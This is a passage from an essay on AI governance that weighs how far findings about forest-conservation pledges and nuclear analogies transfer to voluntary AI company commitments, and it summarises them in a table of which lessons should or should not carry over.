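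Many critics doubt that analogies are much use for governing AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear technology. Critics object that AI is a general-purpose technology made of software, private companies dominate it, it changes quickly, and people disagree about its risks. Some of the works also point out that history doesn't show what would have happened otherwise, and that a single case is a poor basis for general conclusions.

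Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without being close. It can provide concepts, help people avoid approaches that failed, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Even learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is a lesson. This is a good reason to study forests, since concepts such as leakage and additionality apply to AI even if the numbers do not. But it doesn't justify using the forest record as a forecast. If similarities and differences both count as lessons, nothing could show that an analogy was bad.

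### Which forest findings carry over?

A finding about forest pledges is more likely to apply to AI if it depends on incentives that both industries share and also holds for a scheme outside forestry.

| Forest finding | Does it transfer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The number of signatories says little about how well they will behave | It should | Signing brings benefits before it brings costs, and Responsible Care attracted dirtier companies |
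| Improvement after a pledge does not prove that the pledge caused it | It should | This is true in any field, and chemical emissions fell without a measurable effect from membership |
| Companies tend to weaken pledges when keeping them becomes expensive | It should | AI companies also face rivals that may not hold back |
| Precise promises are easier to check | It should | It was clear which DNA experiments the biologists' moratorium covered |
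| Outside monitoring improves compliance | It may | It depends on access and penalties, and certification did not measurably reduce chemical emissions |
| Pressure from large customers can win a pledge | It may | It won the Soy Moratorium, but few AI customers have demanded anything similar |
| Leakage falls as more companies join | It may | The logic is similar, but nobody has measured it for AI, and users can download open models |
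| A pledge with partial coverage still does some good | It should not for catastrophes, but may for everyday harms | One disaster may be too many, whereas fewer scams are always better |
| The estimates of forest saved and clearing displaced | They should not | They depend on land, crops and prices |
| A good pledge can last almost 20 years | It should not | AI companies rewrite their policies within months |

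The finding about expensive pledges is the most important one that should transfer to AI, but it is a tendency with exceptions. Anthropic, for example, refused to drop its two limits on military use. The biologists also accepted delays to their own work, but they knew that the wait would probably be short and that their rivals were waiting too. An AI company that pauses alone can't count on either.
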